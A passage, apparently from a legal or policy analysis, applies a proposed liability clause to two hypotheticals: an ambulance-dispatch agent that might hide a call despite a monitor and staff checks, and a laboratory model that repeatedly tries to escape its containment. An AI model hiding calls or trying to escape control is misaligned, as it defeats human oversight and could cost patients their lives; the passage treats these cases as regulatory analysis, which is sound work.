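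Under this clause, the developer of the ambulance agent would probably satisfy the limit easily, because the agent could not cause a catastrophe. The developer would still have to adopt the monitor and the staff checks. If the agent hid a call despite these precautions and the patient died, the family would receive compensation without having to name a precaution that would have saved the patient.

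The laboratory model that keeps trying to escape would be treated very differently. As long as experts disagree about how much harm an escaped copy would do, the authority could hardly be satisfied that the risk was below the limit. The developer could study the model in a sealed environment, but the first subsection would in effect prohibit connecting it to outside networks or selling it until the developer found either a remedy or convincing evidence that an escape would do little harm.
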